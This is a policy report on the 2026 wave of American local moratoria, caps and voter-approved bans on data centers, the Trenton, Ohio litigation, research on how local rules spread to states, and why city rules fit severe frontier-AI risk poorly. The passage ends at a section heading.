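In 2026, pausing or banning data centers became the most common way for American local governments to restrict anything connected with AI. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had done so by October 7, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). By comparison, roughly 20 local governments have banned police face searches, and 14 have banned rent-setting software. Data centers are easier to regulate than the programs that run in them because a company cannot hide a building the size of several warehouses, and cities have regulated buildings for a century. New York City, by contrast, has trouble finding out which employers use hiring software.

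A data center houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Some store files and run websites, and others train or run AI models. Local limits generally apply to both kinds alike, but AI has made new data centers much larger. The developer Prologis is building one in Trenton, Ohio, that would draw 250 megawatts. At full load all year, it would use about as much electricity as 200,000 American homes.

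### What residents object to

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and cooling them causes two of the most common complaints. Fans and chillers hum day and night, and some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water. Most sites also keep backup diesel generators, which make noise and fumes whenever staff test them. A large campus can cover hundreds of acres, often of farmland.

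Residents also worry about their electricity bills. A utility may need new power plants and lines to serve one large customer, and state regulators decide how much of that cost other customers share. Residents of a town that keeps a data center out may therefore still have to help pay for one elsewhere on the same utility's grid.

Electricity prices, water, noise and air pollution were the main reasons for petitions against data centers in several cities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot*. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI built one of the world's largest AI training sites, and neighbors complained about its gas turbines. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that a draft ordinance there also mentions substations, battery storage, wastewater, traffic, lighting and vibration.

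Secrecy makes the opposition angrier. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that some developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which has led to calls for more openness. In Wiscasset, Maine, officials discussed a $5 billion data center on town land before the public knew about it. The project is no longer going ahead, but the talks cost the town nearly $250,000 in federal money for affordable housing.

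Data centers bring tax revenue and construction work but few permanent jobs. According to *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026), an article from the National Association of Counties, a county might have welcomed a data center two years earlier. The article cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans did not want one built near them.

Public nuisance law would not help these residents much. Santa Monica sued over noise that was already keeping people awake, but judges rarely block a building before it is built, and having to pay a share of a power bill is not a nuisance. Zoning avoids both problems because courts usually defer to a council's zoning decisions, even if nobody has measured the noise yet.

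### Pauses, caps and votes

Most councils start with a moratorium. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, usually to write standards rather than to ban data centers permanently. The pauses vary in length. The Memphis council tied 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. Marshalltown, Iowa, chose four months, and Lochbuie, Colorado, chose five years. Lochbuie's mayor wrote in *Your Town or City Can Be the Next* (Common Dreams, 2026) that towns had to act because Congress would not.

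Independence County, Arkansas, has placed a moratorium on data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply, though nobody had proposed one there. A moratorium that long works much like a ban and is easier to challenge than a short one. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a "taking" of property that required compensation. But the Court suggested that judges should be especially skeptical of moratoria longer than a year.

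In November, Boulder County, Colorado, replaced its moratorium with a permanent limit of 50 kilowatts per data center (VandenEinde, 2026, *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers*). A single rack of current AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so the limit allows a server room but no AI data center of practical size.

The main tools look like this:

| Tool | How it works | Example |
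|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The city accepts no applications for a set time | Edmond, Oklahoma, until June 30, 2027 |
| Size cap | Data centers above a power limit are illegal | Trenton, Ohio, 25 megawatts |
| Full ban | The land-use plan has no place for data centers | Monterey Park, California |
| Zoning | A data center needs land with suitable zoning | Unincorporated parts of Adams County, Ohio |
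| Voter approval | Residents vote on each large project | Grove City, Ohio, above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day |
| Financial guarantee | Developers who want tax breaks must offer the community security | Perry, Ohio |

Voters have adopted many of these rules. In the first such vote, in April 2026, two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require voter approval for any special tax district worth more than $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Such districts are a common way of subsidizing large projects.

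In June, more than 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban on data centers. Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban* describes it as probably the first passed by American voters. The developer, HMC StratCap, had already withdrawn its proposal in March. The vote still mattered because a council can reverse its own ban but not one that voters have passed. Amy Wong, who campaigned for the measure, told Governing that developers could no longer get rid of the ban by funding friendly council candidates. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the vote showed that the area was "closed for business".

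On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article in the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development. As of August, Ballotpedia had counted only eight certified measures for the whole year.

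The 40 results included 17 full or partial bans, three six-month moratoria in Maine, and nine advisory votes with no legal force. Twenty-one of the 40 votes took place in Ohio. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results are weak evidence of how an average town would vote. The Gallup poll is better evidence of national opinion, and its findings are consistent with the ballot results.

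### Why the totals differ

Totals for local limits on data centers range from nearly 500 to nearly 700 because trackers count different things. Scripps News counted communities that had passed a moratorium or ban. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide* gave a higher number two months earlier, in August, so growth cannot explain the gap.

The longest list comes from FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that maps oil, gas and data center projects. In August it had nearly 700 entries, including bans, zoning updates and other protective rules. Only 84 percent of them, a little under 590, were in force. A county that passes a pause and later a zoning rule may also appear twice on a list of measures but only once on a list of communities. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026), by the news site CalMatters, counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans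 in the state since June, but some are only proposals. Scripps News' figure is the best count of places that have stopped new data centers, at least temporarily.

The Daily Yonder, a news site that covers rural America, compared FracTracker's list with the places where companies plan to build. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that about 25 percent of the measures were in rural counties, but developers plan to put two-thirds of new facilities in rural communities. Tilton suggests that metropolitan areas acted first because they have hosted data centers for longer. Rural opponents also have fewer local newspapers to tell them what developers are planning.

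A quarter is more than the rural share of the population, since about 14 percent of Americans live in counties that the federal government classes as nonmetropolitan. Rural residents seem at least as willing as others to restrict data centers, but much of the construction is planned for counties that have no rules yet.

### Trenton's 25-megawatt cap

Prologis' data center project in Trenton is a case in which a ban came after the permits. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) gives the timeline. In 2025 the city changed its zoning to allow data centers in an industrial district. It then approved Prologis' plans for a building of nearly one million square feet, which reports have linked to Amazon's cloud business. On December 16 it issued a zoning certificate, which Prologis calls a "formal determination" that the use was legal. A neighbor appealed against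 the site plan in April 2026 and lost in June, and the city kept issuing permits during the appeal.

Other residents petitioned to amend the city charter to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, but the city rejected the petition. The charter required signatures from a tenth of the "electors". The council took this to mean all 8,197 registered voters and required 820 signatures, while the residents counted only the 1,277 people who had voted the previous November, which put the requirement at 128. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously sided with the residents and ordered a vote, according to Direct Message News' *The Ohio Supreme Court just ordered Trenton* (2026). The amendment passed on November 3 with about 80 percent of the vote.

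Trenton's cap is close to the level at which some states start classifying a customer as a "large load." State definitions of the term range from 20 to 100 megawatts, according to *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Prologis' data center would draw ten times Trenton's cap.

On November 9, lawyers for the residents demanded that the city revoke Prologis' zoning certificate. Three days later, Prologis sued the city in federal court. It argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and that the city cannot apply it to a project with vested rights. A vested right lets an owner finish a project under the rules that applied when the government approved it. Prologis says it has met Ohio's test for vested rights because it holds valid permits and has spent more than $42 million.

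Prologis's argument about vested rights is much stronger than its challenge to the amendment itself. If a city could cancel permits after construction had begun, building anything would be risky, including housing. But judges usually defer to ordinary land-use rules such as a cap on future projects. Prologis will probably finish its data center, and the cap will probably stop the next one. Prologis was still building in mid-November (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*).

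Trenton says it will defend the amendment, but the residents do not trust it to. On November 19 they asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). Their suspicion is understandable, because the city rezoned the land, approved the project and tried to keep the amendment off the ballot. If the residents are not parties, the city could settle on terms they oppose, and they would probably have no right to appeal.

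The city also has a legitimate reason to want a settlement. If it revoked the certificate and a court made it repay the $42 million Prologis has spent, the bill would come to more than $5,000 per registered voter.

### When a project is safe from a new ban

Two weeks before Trenton voted, the Ohio Supreme Court decided a case about a developer in a weaker position. Bristolville 25 Developer wanted to build four three-story data centers in Lordstown, a village in northeastern Ohio. The developer submitted a draft site plan in October 2025. The next day the village's planning administrator replied that a ban was pending, and two weeks later the council passed it. In January the council replaced the ban with a six-month moratorium, which it later extended to the end of 2026.

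Bristolville asked the court to make the village finish its review under the old rules. The company relied on *Gibson v. Oberlin*, a 1960 decision that secures an owner's right to a building permit once the owner applies for it. On October 20, 2026, the court unanimously refused, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). In Lordstown, a developer can apply for a zoning permit only after the planning commission has approved its final site plan. Bristolville had submitted a first draft, so it had not yet applied for a permit and had no vested right to one.

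Prologis is far past that point, since it has its certificate and is building. Ohio villages can still learn from Lordstown that a review with several steps before the permit application gives a council time to react.

Other places protect developers from new rules at an earlier stage. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission voted 5–0 on November 12 to approve a data center because the developers had submitted their plans before the city tightened its zoning in October. Residents opposed it, but the chairman said the commission had to apply the old ordinance. The developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as they could.

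Because of these rules, many communities now act before any developer arrives. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium in June. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, acted because developers had approached neighboring communities. In places like these, no developer has a permit or construction spending to cite in court.

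Developers have had mixed results against moratoria. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's suit, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. A developer usually has to identify a property interest, such as land or a permit, before it can argue that the government took it unfairly. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can revise its claims and refile. The ruling is a win for the local government but does not settle whether such moratoria are legal.

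Texas counties have less power than cities to limit data centers because they lack general zoning authority. The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to deter a rural county that could not easily pay to defend itself. Arauz Peña (2026), in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, reports that such threats have made it hard for communities there even to slow construction. A Texas city has more control over land inside its limits, but developers looking for cheap land often want to build outside them.

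### Why states may not step in

Most states overruled their cities on ride-hailing, but data center companies have a harder time making the case for similar help. Christian Britschgi argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in September 2026 that states would not overrule local limits on data centers. States have forced cities to accept more housing because state lawmakers tend to favor growth more than local councils do. But data centers have become so unpopular that governors who once courted them now issue orders restricting them.

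In the summer of 2026, New York governor Kathy Hochul introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (warehouse-sized) data centers, to last one year. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had sided with Uber against Austin, ordered a pause on new grid connections and an audit of data center projects. But Maine governor Janet Mills vetoed a state moratorium, and other states were hesitant to copy New York's, according to Aton.

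Ride-hailing companies also had an advantage that data centers lack, because customers lost a service they liked when Uber left Austin. If Trenton had kept Prologis out, its residents could still have used all the same AI services, because the servers can be anywhere. Residents near a data center bear most of the noise while people everywhere share the benefit, so voters who ban one locally lose very little apart from tax revenue.

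Britschgi expects Washington to give data centers more support. On August 31 President Donald Trump called them the "Golden Goose" and wrote that communities that reject them would end up "backwards and poor". In July 2025 Trump had signed an order to speed up their federal permits and make federal land available, where local zoning has much less force. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed reducing federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power. Neither the order nor Cotton's proposal overrides a town's zoning decision on private land.

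Congress could go further, and Britschgi points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. That law left cities in charge of where cell towers go, but it barred them from effectively prohibiting wireless service or rejecting a tower over radio emissions that met federal limits. A similar law could let towns regulate data centers' noise and distance from homes but stop them from banning large facilities outright. It is unlikely to pass soon because members of Congress would have to vote against the wishes of most of their constituents.

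### Moved, delayed or cancelled

Local opposition has stopped or slowed data center projects worth $68 billion, according to news reports listed in Data Center Watch's September briefing. That is about eleven times the value of the $6 billion data center planned for Wilmington, Ohio, where voters rejected the rezoning of all four sites in November.

But the headlines describe the projects as "disrupted" or "on hold", not cancelled. The total is also a sum of announced budgets, which developers can revise or never spend. Data Center Watch sells reports on the political risks of these projects, so it has a commercial interest in a large number. Developers also commonly approach several utilities or towns about the same project before choosing one, so a town may refuse a project that the developer would have built elsewhere anyway.

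In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously declined to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The site lay outside the city, so the developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept it and redesigned the cooling to work without the city's water. The refusal affected water use but probably not the amount of computing.

The public counts of blocked projects don't include whether each developer added the same capacity at another site, so they can't be used to measure a real reduction. The best available evidence is what companies need from a site. A data center that answers users' requests benefits from being near them, but one that trains AI models can be almost anywhere with enough power and a good network connection. Metropolitan bans therefore mainly affect data centers that serve nearby users, since training sites can move to the rural counties where developers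 already plan to build most new facilities.

Relocating a data center still takes time. Aton notes that a mixture of local rules adds delay and expense, and that companies find it hard to lobby hundreds of local governments at once. A site with a grid connection is also hard to replace, since a new connection can take years. A ban on building at such a site may delay new capacity even if the company has plenty of other land.

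*AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, an article from the government-relations firm MultiState, warns that ballot limits could have "substantial" effects on AI capacity but offers no estimate. So far, these limits have probably moved or delayed data centers more than they have reduced total capacity. Statewide pauses are more likely to reduce the total, especially one that limits grid connections in Texas, which has attracted a large share of the country's new data centers. If several large states did the same for more than a year, companies would have to build less or build abroad.

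### Reasons that leave out the models

Memphis, Marshalltown and Boise have justified their pauses by citing electricity, water, noise, emissions and other effects of the buildings. None of them cited what AI models can do or whether they are dangerous. A few of the hundreds of local measures may refer to AI itself, and some voters surely oppose data centers because they fear AI or expect it to take their jobs. Councils have a legal reason to leave these concerns out, because a zoning rule is easiest to defend when it addresses how a use affects the surrounding land.

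Similar restrictions existed before the AI boom. In 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality stopped approving data centers for a year because of the land and electricity they used. Singapore's national government paused new ones the same year, so it is unclear whether cities abroad acted before national governments. In the United States, Lordstown passed its ban about eight months before New York's statewide pause.

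The newer pauses come earlier than a typical local nuisance ban. Boise had no applications for what it calls "mega data centers" when its council approved a moratorium on November 10, so residents had nothing to complain about yet. The pause is therefore preventive, like risk-focused regulation, and a limit in megawatts resembles the training-compute thresholds in AI law. But Boise was trying to prevent noise, heat and heavy demand for water and power. A developer could address those concerns by installing quieter fans, recycling its cooling water and paying for its own power lines, without changing the models it trains there.

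## Whether local bans lead to state and national law

New York paused large data centers statewide in 2026, after towns in other states had passed bans and pauses. This sequence fits an old idea about federal systems, that small governments try policies and larger ones adopt those that work.

The best-known statement of the idea is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case. The Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice and let the state refuse one if existing companies met the demand. Brandeis wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". City officials now apply the image to local government too. Bauer and colleagues quote the mayor of Rancho Cordova, California, who calls municipalities "laboratories of democracy".

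The comparison works only if an experiment's effects stay within the place that runs it and other governments learn from the results. Cities meet both conditions less easily than states do, because the next town may be a mile away and the state can cancel the experiment before anyone learns from it.

### How smoking rules reached the states

Smoking rules offer the best evidence, because many cities and states passed them and researchers know when they did. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, tested whether local rules made a state law more likely. They expected two opposite effects. In a "snowball effect", state lawmakers learn from local rules that voters will accept the policy, and restaurants in cities with rules want competitors in the next town to face the same ones. In a "pressure valve effect", the people who care most about the problem win a local rule and stop pressing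 the state.

They followed all 50 states from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of cigarettes outside full packs. For each year, they calculated the share of each state's population living in cities of at least 50,000 people that already had a similar rule. They then used a statistical model to estimate how that share affected the state's chance of acting in a given year, controlling for its politics, its tobacco industry, its lobbyists and what neighboring states had done.

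On average, local rules made no detectable difference, but their effect varied widely between states, and one of the clearest differences was linked to legislators' pay. Where legislators received no salary, a state with no local restaurant rules had about a 4 percent chance of restricting smoking in restaurants in a given year, and almost no chance once half the population lived under local rules. Where legislators earned $70,000 (in 2000 dollars), the chance rose from under 2 percent to more than 16 percent with the same increase in local coverage. At $35,000, it was about 2.5 percent either way.

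Shipan and Volden use salary as one measure of how professional a legislature is. Full-time legislators with staff can study what cities have tried, and an ambitious one may want credit for taking a popular rule statewide. Part-time legislators are more likely to decide that the cities have dealt with the problem. Using a broader index of professionalism, they found that local laws made a state law less likely in just over half of the states, had roughly no net effect in about a third, and made one more likely in the rest.

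The influence of health groups also mattered, at least for the rules on pack sales. In states where these groups had little influence, covering another 10 percent of the population with local rules cut the odds of a state law by 56 percent. In states where they were among the ten most influential lobbies, the same increase raised the odds by about 16 percent.

States copied each other more reliably than they copied cities. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a smoking law raised its odds of adopting one by 59 percent. Federal money also influenced states. The odds of a state law on pack sales tripled after Congress threatened in 1992 to withhold grants from states that did not keep cigarettes from minors.

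The study is a limited guide to technology because Shipan and Volden left preemption, in which a state overrides local rules, for later work. Too few states had used it for them to study its causes. States usually responded to local smoking rules by adopting something similar or doing nothing, but they mostly cancelled local rules on ride-hailing. A professional legislature also has the staff to write a good preemption law. California's legislature, one of the most professional in the country, limited what cities can do about car chargers.

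### Why one city copies another

A local rule can also spread to other cities. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied the same kinds of smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities and distinguished four reasons why a city might or might not follow other governments. The table gives their estimate for each reason, tested separately.

| Mechanism | What happens | Situation they measured | Odds that a city adopts the rule |
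|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | A city sees that a rule has worked elsewhere | Another 10 percent of the state's population lives under local rules | 49 percent higher |
| Competition | A city fears losing customers to its neighbors | Three nearby cities of the same size have no rule | 14 percent lower |
| Imitation | A city wants to resemble a more prominent one | The nearest bigger city has the rule | Three times as high |
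| Coercion | The state acts first | The state has its own similar law | 26 percent lower |
| Coercion | The state takes away local power | The state preempts local rules | 94 percent lower |

When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms into one model, the estimate for imitation fell by more than half, because much of what looked like imitation was learning. Imitation's effect also faded within a couple of years, while the effects of learning and competition lasted. Bigger cities learned more from others and were less influenced by competition with their neighbors.

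The study of smoking rules could not observe learning directly, so it measured how much opportunity each city had to learn. That is reasonable for smoking rules, which cities rarely repealed and later research found effective, but harder to justify for technology bans. San Francisco's ban on police face searches inspired others within weeks, before anyone could know whether it reduced wrongful arrests, so imitation probably explains more of that early wave.

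State preemption can briefly increase the number of local rules. When North Carolina decided to preempt local smoking rules, it gave local governments three months to pass rules that would stay in force. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

Shipan and Volden also found more local smoking rules in states with many tobacco lobbyists. They cautiously suggest that campaigners who expected to lose in the state legislature went to city councils instead. If so, a cluster of local bans may mean that a state law is unlikely. The campaign for driverless car rules in Minneapolis looks similar, since it reached the council after the legislature failed to pass anything.

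### AI localism

Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane coined the term "AI localism" for decisions by local officials about how their communities use and govern AI. Their 2020 article, *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism*, argued that cities were running policy experiments that everyone could learn from. *Announcing AI Localism* (2020), from the GovLab, a New York research group that Verhulst co-founded, adds that local rules often fill gaps left by state, national and global ones. On this view, officials close to a problem understand the trade-offs better.

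Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest version of the argument for local engagement. They think local government brings knowledge of local conditions, more trust, informal community consent, and better decisions when randomly selected residents deliberate together. Their most persuasive point is about enforcement. They could find hardly any concrete effect from a global citizens' assembly on climate, which produced a declaration of seven one-sentence statements, whereas a city council can pass an ordinance and fine people who ignore it.

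Their evidence that local government is leading is weaker. They cite a GovLab database of 153 examples, but only one of its seven categories covers binding laws. The others include statements of principle and programs that teach the public about AI. The database is useful for finding ideas but cannot show that cities make law first. Marcucci and colleagues, also writing for the GovLab, concede that local decisions can be bad. They describe Toronto's plan to let Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company, collect sensor data in a waterfront district. The plan collapsed in 2020 after residents objected. They also say that cities still need national policy.

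Cities do learn from each other about their own use of AI. The GovAI Coalition, started by San José, shares policy templates that other public agencies can adopt, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A small town without a technology lawyer can use them, which addresses the weakness that Shipan and Volden found in smaller cities. But a city's rules for its own use of AI don't cover many of the most coercive uses. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 cases and found that federal agencies mostly used AI for surveillance and enforcement, while cities mostly used it to deliver services.

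### The case against a patchwork

Opponents of local rules argue that companies cannot follow a different law in every jurisdiction. The R Street Institute's *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution* warns of a "costly patchwork" that would burden small developers while they face foreign competitors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that digital experiments can have disruptive effects beyond a state's borders. This directly challenges Brandeis's assumption that one state's mistakes would not harm the rest of the country.

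The objection is strongest for a product that works the same way everywhere, such as a chatbot. It has little force for buildings or police departments, since a data center in Ohio does not have to meet Colorado's zoning rules. Rent-setting software falls in between. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Why We Can’t Afford to Let Disorderly State and Local Rules Disrupt* argues that local limits favor rigid rents and deprive tenants of good deals. But most of the city bans still allow software that uses public data, so landlords can still cut rents when apartments are empty. The seller has to track which cities forbid which data, which is a real burden but manageable for a national company.

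A national law could end the patchwork, but Congress has not passed one. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributes the push to block state rules to conservative ideology, money and fear of China. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". Six months later the White House had given no sign of suing any state or withholding money, according to the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, many of them narrower than earlier ones.

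GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would displace state laws on AI development for three years. Such a law could also displace city rules if its wording covered local governments. Hung (2026) asks what would happen to Portland's facial recognition ordinance if Congress gave local governments no say. The draft would probably not affect Portland's ordinance, which regulates the technology's use.

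Debate in Congress can slow state lawmaking. According to USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, a 2015 follow-up study by McCann, Shipan and Volden found that national discussion made some states less likely to pass their own smoking laws. These states had less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, and may have hoped that Congress would act for them. The rise in AI bills suggests that this has not happened with AI overall, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

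### Which government acted first

The table lists the earliest known rules written for each technology, mainly in the United States. It leaves out resolutions without legal force and older general laws such as taxi licensing and antitrust. Earlier local rules may exist in small towns that nobody has surveyed.

| Technology | First local rule | First state rule | First national rule | What happened to local rules |
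|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | Seattle, 2014 | California, 2013 | None | Overridden in most states |
| Rental e-scooters | California cities, 2018 | Rules for riders only, before 2018 | None in the US; Germany, 2019 | Copied by other cities, then replaced by permits |
| Delivery robots | Washington, D.C., pilot, 2016 | Virginia, 2017 | None | Limited by many states |
| Robotaxis | None known on passenger service | Nevada, 2011 | Crash reporting, 2021 | Overridden in advance |
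| Drones | Iowa City, 2013, city use only | Limits on police use, 2013 | FAA policy, 2007 | Flight rules overridden; zoning survives |
| Police facial recognition | San Francisco, 2019 | Oregon and New Hampshire, earlier, body cameras only | None in the US; EU, in force 2025 | Copied by about 20 places; some repealed |
| Rent-setting software | San Francisco, 2024 | New York, 2025 | None; settlement with RealPage, 2025 | Copied by cities and New York State |
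| Hiring software | New York City, 2021 | Illinois, video interviews only, 2019 | None in the US; EU, adopted 2024 | Not closely copied |
| Data centers | Lordstown, Ohio, 2025, or earlier | New York, 2026 | None in the US | Copied by hundreds of communities |

Cities clearly acted first in three of the nine cases: rental scooters, rent-setting software and data centers. For ride-hailing, robotaxis and drones, a state or the national government acted before any city had a binding rule on private operators that was likely to survive in court. The other three cases depend on what counts as a city acting first. San Francisco passed the first full ban on police face searches, and New York City required the first bias audits, but some states had already regulated part of each subject. Washington, D.C., approved delivery robots before any state did, but the District functions as both a city and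 a state, and San Francisco's restrictions on the robots came after several state laws.

The broader claim by Marcucci and colleagues, which covers both cities and states, is better supported. Among these American cases, only the drone rules started in federal agencies. The pattern is less consistent outside the United States, since Germany legislated on scooters before its cities had to deal with rental fleets.

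A state may pass a law like a city's without having copied it. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, in which governments influence each other, from policies simply becoming more alike. San Francisco's rent software ban and New York State's law both followed the same journalism and the same lawsuits against RealPage, so each might have passed without the other. European privacy law influenced the EU's rule on live face recognition at least as much as any American city did. No American city's ban in the table has become a national law, though the federal settlement with RealPage resembles the city bans on rent software.

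### What the outcomes have in common

The best predictor of the outcome is which level of government holds the legal power. Cities have kept most of their control over their own police, sidewalks and land, but have lost control over cars and airspace, where a higher government was already in charge. Delivery robots fit this pattern less well because they use sidewalks, yet Bauer and colleagues found that 25 states and Washington, D.C., had laws on them by September 2023. Thirteen of those laws expanded local authority, twelve left cities some power with limits, and only West Virginia's removed it completely. Local control over a subject also doesn't guarantee that a ban will survive. Denton's fracking ban was about land use, and Texas still cancelled it.

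Money and access at the state capital seem to matter more than customers in winning state protection from city rules, although a popular service makes that money and access more effective. Uber won in Texas despite losing the vote in Austin, and robotaxi companies got protection from city rules before they had any passengers there. Scooter companies have had plenty of riders, but most have still had to accept city permits.

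Whether a local rule leads to state or national law depends partly on how far the harm spreads. A scooter on a sidewalk in San Francisco does not bother anyone in Fresno, so once San Francisco has a permit system, its residents have little reason to ask for a state law, and the pressure valve effect prevails. Harm that crosses city limits gives people a reason to keep seeking a wider law. Police in Austin sent face searches to a suburb, and a data center can raise electricity bills for everyone on the same grid. Shipan and Volden expected a snowball to be more likely when there are such spillovers or when a city controls only part of the problem, but they tested neither idea.

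Spillovers lead states to intervene, on behalf of either companies or residents. They helped Uber win weaker statewide rules, but spillovers from data centers have so far helped residents, perhaps because data centers are so unpopular.

These are guesses fitted to nine cases after the outcomes were known. Shipan and Volden studied three policies across 50 states, with 2,256 observations, and still found an average effect close to zero. Ride-hailing also had state regulators, rich companies, loyal customers and trips across city lines all at once, so nobody can say which decided the result. A fair test would choose the technologies before looking at what happened to them.

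### The bans that people forget

Early local bans on cars did not lead to state or national bans. Around 1900, several cities closed their parks to cars, which frightened horses and raised dust. Mackinac Island, a Michigan resort, banned "horseless carriages" in 1898, and Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts, kept cars out until its voters allowed them in 1918. As cars became common, states took over registration and traffic law and generally stopped towns from banning cars, though Mackinac Island still has its ban.

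New York City banned pinball machines in 1942 as a form of gambling, and Los Angeles and Chicago also banned them. New York lifted its ban in 1976, and almost none of it remains in law.

People remember the rules on genetic research that Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted in the 1970s, and mostly forget these others. The selection of nine technologies in the table is biased in the same way, because each became well known through a lawsuit, a public vote or a fight with a state. Nobody has counted the local bans that councils quietly repealed or towns stopped enforcing. The share of local bans that lead to state or national law is therefore probably lower than the famous cases suggest.

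## What city-by-city rules would mean for regulation aimed at severe AI risk

Local bans usually begin when someone notices a problem, as the neighbors of Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica did. The gravest risks that researchers and lawmakers associate with frontier models include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Either might cause a single disaster. The developer's neighbors would notice nothing beforehand, and the victims could live on another continent.

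### Five questions about a technology

A city rule works best when residents can perceive the harm, the harm comes from a particular place, and the city has some legal power over that place. It also helps if stopping the activity locally reduces the harm and the operator cannot continue it in the next town.

| | Robotaxi depot | Police face search | Rent-setting software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
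| Can residents perceive the harm? | Yes, every night | Rarely | Rarely | Not the gravest risks, until something happens |
| Does it have a site? | Yes | The police department | The apartments | Offices and data centers, but copies can run anywhere |
| Does the city have power over it? | Zoning and nuisance suits, within state limits | Yes, as the employer | Yes, over landlords | Very little over training |
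| Does a local stop reduce the harm? | Yes, for the neighbors | Mostly | Yes, for local tenants | Hardly at all |
| Can the operator move next door? | Yes, and the noise moves too | Officers can ask the next town's police | No, the buildings stay put | Yes |

The rent software bans show that cities can ban a harmful practice even when residents did not perceive the harm themselves. Journalists and antitrust lawyers uncovered the pooling of rent data, and cities such as Berkeley could then act because landlords cannot move their buildings elsewhere.

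A frontier model does badly on all five questions, and the last two matter most. Moving Waymo's depot to another town would stop it from disturbing the sleep of Santa Monica's residents, but moving a dangerous training run to another county would leave the residents who had objected in as much danger as before. Cities may be able to do more about the frequent, local harms that frontier models can also cause, such as scams.

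### A city's share of a national benefit

Even a council that could stop a dangerous project would have little financial reason to do it. Suppose that a city of 100,000 people, in a country of 330 million, is home to an AI developer, and that banning the company's riskiest work would spare the country $10 billion a year in expected harm, spread evenly over the population. The city would receive about 0.03 percent of that benefit, or about $3 million, which is $30 per resident. If the company left and took $20 million a year in wages and taxes with it, residents would lose an average of $200 each and gain $30, although the country would gain 500 times what the city lost.

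The example also assumes that the ban works. If the company did the same work somewhere else, the city would lose the $20 million and nobody would be safer.

Noise works the other way, because the people near a depot or a data center get almost all the benefit of a quiet night.

A large state has much more reason to act than a city. California has about 39 million people, so its share of the same benefit would be about 12 percent, or $1.2 billion. California's engineers and customers also make the state harder for an AI company to leave than one city.

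Voters do not decide everything by their own share of the costs. Atlanta's council banned armed robots that its police did not own, and people may support a safety rule because they care about strangers. But the cost shares suggest that cities will make many rules about noise and very few about catastrophes, which matches the record so far.

### What laws on frontier models require

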